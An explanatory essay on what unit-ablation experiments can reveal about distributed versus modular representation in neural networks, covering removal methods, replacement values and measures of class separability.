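# Distributed and modular representation in deep networks: what unit ablation can test

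## Units, layers, and what "distributed" and "modular" mean

In unit ablation, researchers silence some of a trained neural network's units, usually by setting their activity to zero, and measure what the network can no longer do. Much of this work concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as digits or garments. Researchers tend to call a network's organisation modular if silencing one group of units ruins recognition of sevens without affecting other digits, and distributed if the same damage slightly worsens recognition of every digit. But both terms cover several claims, and an ablation result can support one claim while contradicting another.

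### From image to class

A feedforward classifier is a chain of layers. The image enters as a list of pixel values, each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, and the last layer gives one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Convolutional layers usually come first and fully connected layers follow, an order that *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) illustrates with the network VGG-M.

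In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every number from the layer before. Its activity is

$$a_i = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

where the $x_j$ are the incoming numbers, the $w_{ij}$ are weights that training has set, and $b_i$ is a constant called the bias. The outer function, $\max(0,\cdot)$, is the rectified linear unit or ReLU: it replaces a negative sum with zero and passes a positive one on unchanged. Take a neuron with weights 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 0.3. Inputs of 2 and 1 give a sum of −0.7, so the neuron stays at zero. Inputs of 2 and 0 give an activity of 1.3.

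A convolutional layer slides kernels, which are small grids of weights, across the image. At each position, a kernel uses the same weights to compute a weighted sum, and the results form a grid of activities called a feature map. The map records where in the image a certain pattern occurs and how strongly. Since one set of weights produces the whole map, it makes sense to treat the map as a single unit. From here on, "unit" means one neuron in a fully connected layer or one whole feature map in a convolutional layer.

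Counting each feature map as one unit gives a much smaller total than counting every neuron. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, trained a small classifier with three convolutional layers of 64 kernels each, two fully connected layers of 512 neurons each, and ten outputs. They count 17,280 neurons before the output layer. The same layers contain 1,216 units, made up of 192 feature maps and 1,024 single neurons.

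Each image produces a pattern of activity across a layer's units, and "representation" refers to such patterns. Asking how a layer represents sevens means asking what patterns images of sevens produce there and what later layers do with them.

### Four claims in one word

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic definition of a distributed representation: a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit.

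Their demonstration included an early ablation experiment. A network with 20 middle units learned to connect 20 three-letter words with arbitrary meanings. It had enough units to give each word its own, but after training each word was represented by many units, which it shared with many other words. The trained network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing any one middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly on several words, without making the network lose any word completely. In 10,000 tests with one unit removed, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it gave the exact meaning of another word.

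Later writers used the term more loosely. A Pittsburgh dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), complained that nobody had given a general answer to what distribution is. One candidate, van Gelder's of 1991, which LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* discusses, was superposition: the same resources represent several items at once. Burton (2000), in *The many ways to distribute distributed representations*, thought that representations can be distributed in so many ways that general statements about their effectiveness have little value. For a classifier, it helps to keep four claims apart:

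- Spread: many units carry one class.
- Sharing: one unit serves many classes.
- Redundancy: several units carry the same information, so that losing one does little harm.
- Depth: a class depends on units in several layers.

Hinton and colleagues' definition combines spread and sharing. It requires neither redundancy nor depth.

A toy network with four units and two classes, A and B, can show how the claims differ. Each class comes in two forms, just as a handwritten seven may or may not have a crossbar. The four numbers in each cell of the table are the activities of units 1 to 4. The readout consists of the trained later layers that turn these activities into a decision. It outputs a class only when it receives the activity that signals that class. In the two "shared" rows, an activity of 2 signals A and an activity of 1 signals B. In the "chained" row, units 1 and 2 are in one layer and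 drive units 3 and 4 in the next, and the readout receives input only from units 3 and 4.

| Arrangement | A, form 1 | A, form 2 | B, form 1 | B, form 2 | Claims that hold | Lost with unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | none | all of A |
| Spread | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 | spread | form 1 of A |
| Duplicated | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 | spread, redundancy | nothing |
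| Shared | 2 0 0 0 | 2 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | sharing | all of A and B |
| Spread and shared | 2 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | spread, sharing | form 1 of A and B |
| Chained | 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 | depth | all of A |

Activity alone does not separate the duplicated arrangement from the chained one, since in both of them two units are active for A and two others for B. Ablation does: without unit 1, the duplicated network works as before and the chained network loses A. But ablating unit 1 has the same result in the private and chained arrangements, and one would have to silence unit 3 as well to find the difference. (Real classifiers always return some class, even on no evidence, so their failures are messier than these.)

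Trained networks mix distributed and local representation. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) silenced the units of a 20-unit layer one at a time in a small digit classifier. Silencing unit 12 lowered accuracy on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 percentage points. Silencing unit 19 hurt the digit 1 far more than any other. The digit 1 therefore depends on at least two units in this layer: unit 12, which it shares with at least three other digits, and unit 19, which is nearly its own. Neither "distributed" nor "local" accurately describes the whole layer.

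Measurements on whole layers are harder to interpret. Meyes and colleagues (2020) silenced a random half of one layer at a time, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the loss for each digit. The loss was largest for the digit 7 and smallest for the digit 3. They suggest that the network uses more of its capacity for sevens, which is a claim about spread, or that it represents threes more redundantly, and the averages are compatible with both explanations.

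They also conclude that the representations of single classes extend across the layers. Taken literally, this is almost trivially true of a plain chain of layers, because every image passes through every layer and silencing any whole layer prevents all recognition. But layers can differ in how much losing the same fraction of their units impairs recognition of a given class. The digits 2 and 7 were most sensitive to damage in the last convolutional layer, while the sensitivity of 1, 8 and 9 was more even across the three convolutional layers.

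### Modular wiring and modular function

"Modular" has a structural and a functional meaning. Structural modularity is a property of the connections. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes modules as groups of units with dense connections inside the group and sparse connections to other groups. A standard measure is

$$Q = \frac{W - C}{M}$$

where $M$ is the number of connections in the network, $W$ is the number that join two units of the same group, and $C$ is the number that would do so on average if one reshuffled the wiring but kept each unit's number of connections. $Q$ is therefore the share of connections that fall within groups, minus the share that chance would put there.

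Functional modularity concerns what the parts of a network do. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, explains functional specialisation as the extent to which a sub-network can do a sub-task independently. For ablation, the relevant criterion is independent failure, in which damage to one group of units impairs one function and spares another, and ideally damage to a second group does the reverse (a double dissociation). A group that can do a sub-task by itself may not meet this criterion, because silencing it impairs nothing if another group duplicates it.

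Ordinary classifiers have little all-or-nothing structural modularity, because every unit in a fully connected layer connects to every unit in the previous layer. Units can form clusters only through differences in connection strength. The survey cites work that found such clusters in some image classifiers, with stronger weights within clusters than between them.

Wiring reveals rather little about function in the one setting where researchers have closely controlled the wiring. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two groups of 100 units. Each group received its own handwritten digit, and the network had to return one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or both even. The groups need to exchange only one bit to solve this task, so each could in principle specialise in its own digit. Béna and Goodman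 varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the groups, which for this design gives a modularity of $Q = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)/(1+p)$, with a maximum of 0.5. Of their three measures of specialisation, two began to rise only when $p$ fell below 0.01, or fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. The third did not increase substantially until $p$ fell to about 0.11. They found little or no specialisation at $Q = 0.35$, which most people would call a clearly modular network.

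These are toy networks, and the thresholds may not carry over to large ones. But a later version of the work, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), again finds that structural modularity does not in general guarantee specialisation. It adds that specialisation emerges only when the features of the environment are meaningfully separable, and preferentially when the network's resources are tight.

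A representation can also be both modular and distributed. The duplicated arrangement in the table spreads each class over two units and is still perfectly modular. Hinton and colleagues already expected distributed patterns to occur within specialised modules, and called their representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, go further and argue that two functions can both involve every unit in a layer and still fail independently, provided each has its own directions (weighted mixtures of units).

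### Lashley's rats

Ablation came to neural networks from brain research, where scientists have disputed for two centuries whether functions are distributed. Pierre Flourens argued in 1824 that the cortex acts as a whole. According to *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, a debate between Goltz and Ferrier in 1881 seemed to settle the dispute in favour of localisation, the view that particular functions are located in particular parts of the brain.

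The American psychologist Karl Lashley reopened it by removing parts of rats' cortex and testing the animals in mazes. He concluded in 1929 that the amount of cortex a rat had lost mattered and the location did not (Gruevska, 2022, *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*). He used the term equipotentiality for the idea that intact areas can take over the work of destroyed ones.

A larger experiment followed in 1933. Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, trained 127 operated rats and 60 intact ones. In four mazes of increasing length, the correlation between the size of the lesion and the number of errors lay between 0.60 and 0.80. For a fifth maze, in which they also trained nearly all the animals, they fitted the curve

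$$E = 38.39\,e^{0.0698L}$$

with $E$ the number of errors and $L$ the percentage of cortex destroyed. Errors double, on this curve, with every ten further percentage points of lost cortex, and the data gave no sign of a threshold below which damage was harmless. Location made less difference. Rats with lesions of about 16%, mostly in the motor, touch or visual area, averaged 154, 173 and 157 errors, against 33 for intact rats. Lesions in the auditory area did less harm (92 errors), and Lashley and Wiley called their evidence on the exact equivalence of areas inconclusive.

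By their own account, the finding was not a general law of the cortex. They list earlier experiments in which lesion size was unrelated to performance, including tests of visual acuity and pattern vision, and they accept that some functions depend on one area in an all-or-nothing way.

The Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk repeated the rat experiments and argued that the heat of the cauterising instrument destroys tissue well beyond the visible wound in such a small brain, so nobody can tell which loss caused which symptom. Artificial networks don't have this problem because a researcher can silence exactly one unit and leave every other weight unchanged.

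A subtler difficulty does carry over. Running a maze draws on many abilities, and the error count combines them, much as overall accuracy combines a classifier's performance on different classes. Suppose a perfect classifier has ten equally common classes and a layer of 20 units. Each class has two units of its own, each responsible for half of that class's images. Silencing any one unit lowers overall accuracy by 5 percentage points, and silencing any four lowers it by 20. The loss depends on how many units are silenced, not on which ones, even though the network is as modular as it could be. The modularity shows up only when accuracy is measured separately for each class.

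### What each view predicts

Researchers usually expect that silencing the units that serve one class in a modular network will stop it from recognizing that class but not the others. In a distributed network, they expect performance to decline gradually, because removing each unit slightly reduces accuracy on many classes.

The same network can show both kinds of failure. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) looked for localisation of function and robustness to damage in five networks trained to steer a robot's metal loop along a wire. They silenced one tenth of a layer at a time. Each ablation pushed the robot's movements in a consistent direction, but no single ablation abolished any movement, and they reported finding both properties.

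Two of the toy networks are clearer exceptions. Removing one unit has no effect on the duplicated network, even though it is modular, but leaves the shared network, which has no modules, unable to recognize either class. The following sections examine whether the two predictions hold in trained networks, starting with what researchers substitute for a silenced unit.

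## How a unit is removed and what takes its place

In an ablation experiment, the researcher chooses the units to silence, overrides their activity in the trained network, runs the test images through the altered network, and compares the results with those of the intact one. Meyes and colleagues did this with the units in the first hidden layer of their small digit classifier. The intact network classified 94.6% of the test digits correctly. Silencing unit 6 reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and silencing unit 12 reduced it by 44.5.

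In larger networks, removing a single unit often has almost no effect on accuracy. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore silenced more and more units and measured how accuracy fell. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, did the same with ten random orders of removal, so that the result would not depend on which units were removed first.

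The override step needs the most care because the researcher must decide where in the computation to intervene and what number to put there.

### Zeroing weights or clamping activity

Meyes and colleagues removed a unit by setting its incoming weights and bias to zero. Morcos and colleagues instead used clamping, which leaves the weights alone and overwrites the unit's output each time the network runs.

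For a plain ReLU unit, the two methods agree if all weights and the bias are set to zero, because the incoming sum is then zero for every image, and so is the output. If the bias $b$ stays in place, the unit outputs $\max(0, b)$ on every image. The methods can also differ for other activation functions. The sigmoid, which maps any sum into the range from 0 to 1, turns zero into 0.5, so a sigmoid unit whose weights and bias are zero still outputs 0.5 on every image.

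Batch normalisation is a less obvious trap. Many convolutional networks include this step, which rescales each feature map, usually between the convolution and the ReLU. In a trained network it turns the convolution's output $z$ into

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the map's mean and standard deviation, stored during training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are two numbers that the network has learned. Zeroing the filter's weights and bias makes $z$ zero, but what comes out is $\gamma(0-\mu)/\sigma+\beta$, which is usually some other number.

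Suppose a filter has $\mu=-6$, $\sigma=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0.5$. Its normalised output has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. After zeroing, the output is 3.5 at every position of every image. This is three standard deviations above the mean, a level the filter rarely reached before, and the ReLU passes it on. If $\mu$ were $+6$, the output would be −2.5, the ReLU would turn it into zero, and the ablation would work as intended.

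Researchers who prune networks (delete units to make them smaller and faster) have run into this problem. *Dep-$L_0$* (2021) explains that zeroing a filter's weights cannot fully remove its influence, because the normalisation retains the filter's statistics. It therefore switches off the feature map after normalisation. *Only Train Once* (2021) sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to zero together with the filter. Clamping is safe only if it comes after the normalisation. In some networks, such as those that *Auto-Train-Once* (2024) describes, normalisation follows the activation function and would turn a zero inserted between the two into a constant again.

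In an early experiment, Meyes and colleagues also ablated groups of filters in VGG-19, a large image classifier, with batch normalisation. They say they eliminated any activation by setting the filters' incoming weights and biases to zero, but they do not mention the normalisation. If the normalisation parameters were left in place, some of the ablated filters still sent a constant signal to the next layer, and that signal caused part of the measured damage.

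### Choosing the replacement value

A clamp needs a number. Researchers have mainly used five kinds:

| Replacement value | Same for every input? | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | yes | fixed in advance |
| Mean | yes | the unit's average activity over a set of inputs |
| Resampled value | no | the unit's activity on another input, drawn at random |
| Matched value | no | its activity on an input that differs only in a detail that changes the answer |
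| Fitted constant | yes | a search for the number that does least damage |

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that it is arbitrary and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the network. The mean is at least in the middle of the unit's activity, but the unit may never take that value. For example, a unit that is at 0 half the time and at 10 the other half has a mean of 5. Resampling avoids this problem because it inserts only values that the unit has actually produced. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled choice and distinguishes it from mean ablation. Mean ablation inserts the average activity once, while resampling inserts many different activities and averages their effects.

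Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, offer a rule for choosing a replacement. They argue that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes what the unit conveyed about the current input, and only this effect shows what the unit was contributing. It may also "spoof" the later layers by inserting false information. For example, if a unit is given the activity it would have for an image of a seven while the rest of the layer responds to a three, the later layers may treat the image as a seven, or receive contradictory signals that they never learned to handle.

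Any replacement that is independent of the current input deletes everything the unit conveyed about it. If one such replacement does more damage than another, the excess must therefore come from spoofing. So Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x,a),\,M(x)\big)$$

Let $M(x)$ be the intact network's output on input $x$, and $M(x,a)$ its output with the unit fixed at $a$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the two outputs disagree, and $a^{*}$ is the constant with the lowest expected loss. Replacing the unit with a random value cannot give a lower expected loss than $a^{*}$, because the result is an average over the losses of many constants, and an average is never below its smallest member. In practice, researchers estimate $a^{*}$ by starting from the unit's mean and adjusting it by gradient descent,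 the step-by-step method also used to train networks. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 such steps.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. They ablated components larger than single units. For the median component, substituting the fitted constant did 11% as much damage as substituting zero, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as substituting the mean. By their reasoning, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component in this test was spoofing. They concede that the fitted constant may still spoof a little. Its definition also doesn't require it to stay within the unit's natural range.

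### Shift and lost information

For a single unit, simple algebra separates much of the avoidable disturbance from the loss of information. Let $h$ be the unit's natural activity on an image, $m$ its mean over all images, $r$ the replacement value, and $w$ the weight of its connection to a neuron in the next layer. Ablation changes that neuron's incoming sum by

$$w(r-h) = w(r-m) + w(m-h)$$

For a constant $r$, the term $w(r-m)$ is the same on every image, so it is a shift unrelated to what the unit conveyed about any particular image. Amjad and colleagues make the equivalent point that fixing a unit at a constant amounts to removing it and changing the biases of the next layer. The term $w(m-h)$ differs from image to image and averages zero. It is the lost information, meaning the variation in the unit that could help distinguish one image from another.

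Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and connects to a ReLU neuron with a weight of 1. The neuron's summed input is normally around 2, with 5 coming from this unit and −3 from everything else. Replacing the unit's activation with zero lowers the sum to around −3, so the ReLU outputs zero on practically every image, and the network also loses whatever information the neuron carried from other units. Replacing the activation with its mean keeps the sum near 2. Both replacements remove the same information from the unit, namely its variation around the mean, which typically changes the sum by about 0.5, a tenth of the shift caused by zeroing.

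Resampling causes no shift on average, but the resampled value adds variation. In the example, the typical change to the sum is $0.5\times\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.7, compared with 0.5 when the mean replaces the unit's value.

Averaged over images, the squared change to the sum under a constant replacement is

$$w^2\big[(r-m)^2 + s^2\big]$$

with $s$ the unit's standard deviation. By this yardstick the mean is always the best constant. But the yardstick ignores how many images the change affects. Consider a ReLU unit that fires at 5 on one image in ten and is otherwise at zero, so that its mean is 0.5. Replacing it with zero leaves nine images out of ten exactly as they were. Replacing it with the mean alters all ten, even though the average squared change is a little smaller (2.25 against 2.5, for a weight of 1). Which is worse for accuracy depends on how close the neurons in the next layer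 are to their thresholds.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) suggests that many neurons have such a default level and depart from it only when the input contains something relevant to them. The paper proposes replacing a neuron's activation with its most frequent value, which would be zero for the rarely active unit and probably near 5 for the steady one.

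The algebra is exact only for the sums in the next layer. After that layer's ReLUs, the effects of the shift and the lost information interact, and a large shift can disturb how later layers separate the classes.

### Unfamiliar activity

Training adjusted the later layers to the activity patterns that real images produce. With any replacement value, an ablated layer may give them patterns that never occurred in training. The damage could then reflect their response to unfamiliar input rather than the loss of anything the unit did. *The Hydra Effect* notes that zeroing usually has this problem unless training included randomly skipped layers.

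Replacing a unit's activity with its value from another real input can still produce a combination of activities that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activities of two units on images of one class fill a disc of radius 1. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), measured from the centre, both lie on its edge. Combining the first unit's activity from one pattern with the second unit's activity from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc, and so never occurs for that class. The same problem arises for every shape except a box whose sides run parallel to the units' axes, in which any value of one unit can occur with any value of the other.

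Unfamiliar activity does not always mislead, however. Grant and colleagues call it harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that stays dormant on natural inputs. Distance from natural activity does not show which has happened. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four language models and tried to identify the interventions that had worked through them. In a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing in every model.

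It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary networks. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on one task. All of these interventions aimed to produce a particular answer. An ablation only has to disrupt an answer, which is much easier, so the low figures are weak evidence that the problem is rare in ablations.

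In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) applied a more direct test to image classifiers. They replaced the output of a whole processing block with its mean and recorded the resulting change in the network's activity. Then they applied a change of exactly the same size at the same place, but shuffled it across the channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. If the block's content matters, the real ablation should do more harm than the shuffled one.

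In DeiT-Small it did, by up to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. In the smallest MambaVision model, the average difference over all blocks was indistinguishable from zero (between −0.044 and +0.016 points). Removing any one block of that model lowers its accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, so there was little damage to explain. Still, it would have been mostly wrong to read those small losses as the value of what each block computes. A comparable control for a single unit would be to add the same change to another, randomly chosen unit in the layer.

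### How much the choice matters

Experiments on small classifiers differ on which constant is best. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Morcos and colleagues found that clamping units to their mean activation did significantly more damage than clamping them to zero. They had computed a separate mean for each position in a feature map, and they used zero from then on.

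Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. In fully connected ReLU networks trained on images of digits and garments, setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their mean if training had included dropout, which randomly zeroes units. The difference was large in the second hidden layer. When training instead penalised large weights, the mean sometimes did less damage, mostly in the first layer, where the gap was small. The unfamiliar-activity objection would predict the advantage of zero after dropout, since units in those networks were often zeroed during training.

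Results from transformers, the design behind most current language models, are just as mixed. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that replacement with zero was too aggressive, so more components had to stay in the model to keep its performance. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found zero more stable than the mean. The shift formula suggests one reason for such disagreements, which is that the two replacement values differ by the unit's mean. Where means are close to zero, the choice should hardly matter.

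Pochinkov and colleagues' data fit this. Most of the neurons they studied have activations centred on zero. When they replaced the activations of half of these neurons in an image classifier, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 48.7% with either zero or the mean, and to 39.3% with values taken from images of random pixels.

The methods agree more closely on the pattern of damage than on its size, and the pattern matters more for questions about organisation. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked the same component first with zero, mean and swapped values. The most useful comparison is in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), because they were testing for modules. They silenced the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task and measured how much accuracy fell on other tasks, both in the same domain and in different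 ones. Their main experiments used matched values because they considered zero to be outside natural activity. They then repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B with the mean and with zero. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first for other tasks in the same domain and then for tasks in different domains.

| Domain of the silenced neurons | Matched value | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
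| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

In all twelve cases the damage falls mainly on the neurons' own domain, so the modular pattern does not depend on the replacement value. However, matched values did two to eight times as much damage within a domain as the other two methods. Han and colleagues expected this because a matched value removes information and also pushes the model towards a wrong answer, which is deliberate spoofing in Li and Janson's terms.

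The replacement value even changes which domain is harmed most by the loss of its own neurons. With matched values or the mean, it is formal reasoning, but with zero, it is language. A researcher who used only one method could easily conclude that one of these domains relies more on its specialised neurons than the other, and another method would contradict that conclusion.

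## How class separability is measured inside a network

Researchers measure class separability at each layer to find where in the network an ablation mixed up the classes, since accuracy only measures whether the network's answers are right. They treat each image as a point whose coordinates are the activities of the layer's units, so a layer of 512 units gives points in a 512-dimensional space. Classes are well separated if the points of each class lie close together and far from the points of other classes. There are several ways to quantify this, and they can give conflicting results.

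### Four measures

The neighbourhood hit (NH) is the average share of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours that belong to its own class:

$$\mathrm{NH}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n_i}{k}$$

where $N$ is the number of points and $n_i$ is how many of point $i$'s $k$ nearest neighbours share its class. Take a layer with a single unit, so that all points lie on a line, and let $k=2$. Class A has points at 0, 1 and 2, and class B at 10, 11 and 12. Every neighbour belongs to the right class, so NH is 100%. Now move B to 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The two nearest neighbours of the point at 2 are 2.5 and 1, and those of the point at 2.5 are 2 and 3.5. Two of the twelve neighbours now belong to the wrong class, and NH is 10/12, or 83%. Meyes and colleagues, who used NH with $k=6$, word their definition so that it could also mean the share of points whose neighbours all belong to the right class. That would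 give 67% here.

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, introduced the generalized discrimination value (GDV). They first rescale each unit's activity to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one half. Then they compute

$$\mathrm{GDV}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left(\bar d_{\text{within}}-\bar d_{\text{between}}\right)$$

with $D$ the number of units, $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ the mean distance between points of the same class, averaged over classes, and $\bar d_{\text{between}}$ the mean distance between points of different classes, averaged over pairs of classes. Randomly shuffled labels give about 0, and lower values mean better separation. Schilling and colleagues give −1 as the value for perfect separation and describe the measure as comparable across tasks with different numbers of classes. The formula doesn't quite bear this out. Two equally large classes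 that have each shrunk to a single point do reach −1, but ten such classes cannot get below about −0.75. The rescaling fixes the average squared distance over all pairs of points, and with ten classes that total is shared among many more between-class pairs.

A Fisher-type ratio compares the distance between class means with the scatter around them. For two classes it is

$$F=\frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{\tfrac12\,(s_A^2+s_B^2)}$$

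where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the class means and $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ the mean squared distances of the points from their own class mean. *Power law scaling for classification accuracy in physical neural networks* (2026) uses a version for many classes, the Hotelling trace criterion. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, turn the ratio upside down and divide the scatter within classes by the scatter between them, so that lower values are better. They call the result "separation fuzziness".

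The fourth measure is the accuracy of a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define as a new classifier

$$f(h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

trained on a layer's activity $h$. The softmax turns the class scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the probe's own weights $W$ and biases $b$, and leaves the network alone.

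The table shows all four measures for points on a line. The last column gives the accuracy of the best single threshold, since a linear probe can learn only a single threshold here.

| Points of A | Points of B | NH ($k=2$) | GDV | Fisher ratio | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 10, 11, 12 | 100% | −0.86 | 150 | 100% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 83% | −0.39 | 9.4 | 100% |
| 0, 1, 2, 20, 21, 22 | 10, 11, 12 | 100% | −0.19 | 0 | 67% |

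In the last row, class A forms two clusters, one on each side of B. The two classes have the same mean, so the Fisher ratio is zero, and the best threshold does no better than always answering A. Yet no point has a neighbour from the wrong class. Split classes also occur in trained networks. Meyes and colleagues trained one of their networks on handwritten Japanese characters, and in their maps of its activity, two of the ten classes stayed split even in the output layer.

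### What each measure ignores

NH depends only on which points are nearest to which, so shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling all the points does not change it. It stays at 100% as long as every neighbour belongs to the right class. Moving B from 10 to 1,000 would not change it, and neither would moving B much closer, provided the classes did not start to mix.

Shifting the data or rescaling any single unit does not change the GDV, though rescaling a unit can change NH. A unit that barely responds therefore counts as much as one that responds strongly. Rotations can change the GDV because they mix the units before the GDV's rescaling step. Schilling and colleagues applied random linear transformations to 10,000 artificial data sets with an average GDV of −0.115. The GDV rose or fell by up to about 0.1.

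A Fisher-type ratio depends only on the mean and scatter of each class. He and Su add that their version stays roughly the same under linear transformations.

A retrained linear probe can also compensate for any invertible affine change in a layer's activity. Suppose the activity changes from $h$ to $h'=Mh+c$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ is a constant vector. If the original probe had weights $W$ and biases $b$, a probe with weights $WM^{-1}$ and biases $b-WM^{-1}c$ gives exactly the same class scores on the new activity, and retraining can find these values. The network's own readout stays fixed during ablation, so its outputs generally change.

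A readout that classifies points below 6 as A and points above 6 as B has 100% accuracy on the first row of the table. If damage in an earlier layer raises every point by 10, class A lies at 10, 11 and 12, and class B at 20, 21 and 22. All four measures stay the same, but the readout now classifies every point as B, and accuracy falls to 50%. Replacing a unit's activation with a constant can cause this kind of shift in the next layer's sums. Classes can therefore remain highly separable after an ablation even if the network can no longer distinguish them.

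Schilling and colleagues object to probes for a different reason. They argue that adding and training a classifier gives the accuracy of a distorted system, whereas the GDV is computed directly from the layer's activity. The word "distorted" seems too strong if the network's weights stay frozen, as they do in Alain and Bengio's method, but the score does also depend on the probe. A probe with enough inputs can memorise its training images, which is partly why Alain and Bengio recommend reducing the number of inputs in large layers.

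### Scores from two-dimensional maps

Meyes and colleagues reduced each layer's activity to a flat map with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbours together, and computed NH by counting neighbours on the map rather than in the full activity. UMAP is closely related to the older t-SNE, which converts the distance between points $i$ and $j$ in the full space into an affinity proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)$. The width $\sigma_i$ adapts to how crowded the area around point $i$ is. On the map, the affinity is proportional to $1/(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)$, and t-SNE moves the map points $y$ until the two sets of affinities match as closely as possible. In effect, both methods pull neighbours together and push other points apart.

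Two dimensions are too few to represent a layer's distances faithfully. Ten classes can all be equally far from one another in a layer of 512 units, but at most three can be on a flat map. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes this "crowding problem", in which clusters that are distinct in the full space may overlap on the map. Such overlap would lower NH. *EmbedOR* (2025) shows the opposite error in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, where UMAP drastically separated 1 from 4 and from 7, although these pairs can be quite similar and easily confused. Maps also vary by chance. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows one UMAP run in which a class seems to cut another in two, and a second run with the same settings in which it does not.

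Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that the gaps on a t-SNE map reveal little about the gaps in the data. For any data set with clusters, they can construct an "impostor" data set with arbitrarily weak clusters that produces exactly the same maps. This works because adding a constant to every squared distance does not change the maps, and a large enough constant makes all points almost equally far apart.

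This proof is less of a problem for NH than for the GDV and the Fisher ratio, which would differ between the original and the impostor. Adding a constant preserves the order of the distances, so both have the same nearest neighbours and the same NH in the full space. A more worrying result for NH on maps, which Bergam and colleagues cite from Snoeck and others (2026), is that any method that draws data in a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

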